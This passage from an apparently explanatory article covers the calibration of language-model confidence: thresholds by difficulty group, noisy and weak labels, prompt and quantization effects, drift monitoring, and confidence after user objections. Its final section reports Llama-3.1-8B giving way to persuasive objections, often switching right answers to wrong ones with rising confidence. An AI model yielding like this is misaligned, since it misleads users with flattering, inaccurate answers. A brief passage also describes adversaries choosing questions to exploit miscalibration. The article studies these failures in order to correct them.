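| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

Salem and colleagues measured difficulty by each model's own uncertainty, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's uncertainty instead, a single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, while separate thresholds failed in 2% to 7%.

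The paper reports that its full method, which sets thresholds for a hierarchy of groups, was safer mostly because it answered fewer questions. In most of its tests, a single threshold that allowed the same number of answers protected each difficulty level about as well. The groups did help to find a safe threshold without knowing in advance how strict it had to be.

Thresholds set on MMLU-Pro worked less well on a new set of science questions. Qwen and Gemma answered none of them, and Llama answered 29%. When the thresholds were set using only labels from the new set, Llama answered 28% with 50 labels, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. With 25 labels it answered none, because even 25 right answers out of 25 aren't enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%.

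### Wrong labels and missing labels

Correctness labels contain mistakes too. If a fraction η of them are flipped at random, a group with true accuracy *a* appears to have accuracy a + η(1 − 2a). With 5% of labels flipped, a true accuracy of 95% appears to be 90.5%, and 20% appears to be 23%. An assistant that correctly states 95% confidence would appear 4.5 percentage points overconfident, and a correction fitted to those labels would make its confidence too low.

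When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels used to set its threshold, Qwen answered 57% of questions instead of 85%. At 10%, it answered 8.5%. Its error rate fell both times, so random mistakes made the model more cautious. Mistakes in one direction could be dangerous, because a grader that marks fluent wrong answers as right will push confidence up, most of all in subjects the grader doesn't know well. Experts should relabel a random sample from each important group so that the auditor can estimate both kinds of mistake in that group. If labels are flipped at random at a known rate η, subtracting η from the observed accuracy and dividing the result by 1 − 2η gives the true accuracy.

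Sometimes an auditor has few ordinary labels but does have a collection of answers known to be right. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show how to estimate the error from such a collection, a larger set of unjudged answers and the overall accuracy. For a group *g*, the signed multiaccuracy error is:

overall accuracy × (share of right answers in g) − (average over all answers of g(x)p(x))

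In the history-and-law example, overall accuracy is 80%, and 325 of the 800 right answers (40.6%) are about law. The first term is 0.8 × 0.406 = 0.325. Law makes up half of all answers, each scored 0.8, so the second term is 0.4. The difference is −0.075, the same as with full labels. To measure multicalibration, the auditor repeats the calculation for each cell.

This requires a random sample of right answers, and the answers users thank an assistant for are probably not a random sample. The auditor must also have the correct overall accuracy. An auditor who wrongly believed it was 85% would estimate the error in law as −0.055. Futami and Ishida's version needs no labelled answers, only two collections with known and different proportions of right answers. In their experiments on real data, estimates from such weak labels could track those from full labels, and weak labels could also improve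 a correction.

### New prompts and new models

Changing the instructions in a prompt can change a model's confidence as much as changing the question. When Salem and colleagues switched Qwen to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 20.3% of the answers that passed the old threshold were wrong, twice the limit. Resetting the threshold cut this to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of questions instead of 67%. Wording the prompt more formally made almost no difference.

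Newer models are also sensitive to prompts. Dai and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna for the probability that a paper would be accepted, and scored how far its answers were from the true probabilities, with 0 being perfect. Adding 50 labelled examples to the prompt worsened the score from 0.199 to 0.411, but examples improved the model's probabilities on credit risk.

Multicalibration gives little protection against someone who chooses questions to mislead. If an assistant answers 84% of statute questions correctly and states 84% confidence in each answer, a person who finds the 16% it gets wrong can ask only those, and the assistant will be wrong every time with the same stated confidence. An auditor can list known kinds of attack as groups, but that protects only against those kinds.

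A new version of the model needs a new audit, and usually a new correction, because the old patches were made for the old model's scores. The same applies after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Salem and colleagues kept average error rates below 10% after quantization, but only by setting new thresholds for each version. At the lowest precision, Gemma answered 6% of questions, down from 29% before quantization.

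Between full audits, an operator can detect many changes in the mix of answers without labels by tracking the share of answers in each group and the spread of confidence scores. Detecting a fall in accuracy requires labels. With 400 fresh labels in a group, a gap of 6 percentage points between average confidence and accuracy is about three times the typical noise. If the operator applies that threshold to 35 groups, the chance of at least one false alarm per check is about 9%. Comparing averages can't replace the full audit because it doesn't detect errors that cancel within a group.

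### When the user objects

A user's objection changes the conversation that the assistant is responding to, so confidence that was calibrated on first answers may not be calibrated afterwards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked three small open models questions from three sets and then sent persuasive messages urging them to change their answers. The table gives the ECE in percentage points, averaged over the nine pairings of model and question set:

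| Source of the confidence | First answer | After one objection |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 17.3 | 28.1 |
| Confidence the model states | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| Small network, fitted to all turns together | 8.5 | 15.2 |
| Small network, fitted to each turn | 5.8 | 4.5 |

Llama-3.1-8B changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In about 24% of the conversations where its confidence rose after the objection, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

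The last two rows compare two ways of fitting the same kind of network, which takes the model's hidden states as input. Fitting it to all turns together repeats the original problem of being right only on average. For Llama on TriviaQA, the ECE was 8.4 points over the whole dataset but 21.3 after one objection. Fitting the network to each turn separately treats each turn as a group, and this reduced the ECE after one objection to 2.3 points.

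"The user disagreed" can also be a group, because the operator knows whether it applies before the assistant replies. If it is on the list of groups, a rise in objections only changes the mix of groups, when it could otherwise make the assistant's confidence miscalibrated.

The right confidence after an objection also depends on the subject. In the earlier example, it was 86% in history and 38% in law, but an assistant that reported 57% in both could pass a check that puts them in a single "disagreed" group. The developer therefore has to list a separate group for each subject, such as "law, and the user disagreed", at least where mistakes are serious.

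The labels for these groups should come from real conversations. Zhang and colleagues challenged right and wrong answers alike, so an objection in their data isn't evidence of whether the first answer was right. A correction fitted to those conversations would give too little weight to users who have noticed a real mistake, while one fitted to sincere users would give too much weight to somebody who objects to everything. Splitting the group by whether the user gives a reason might help separate these two kinds of user. Changed and unchanged answers should probably be separate groups too, since a model that gives way to pressure may be much less accurate when it changes its answer.
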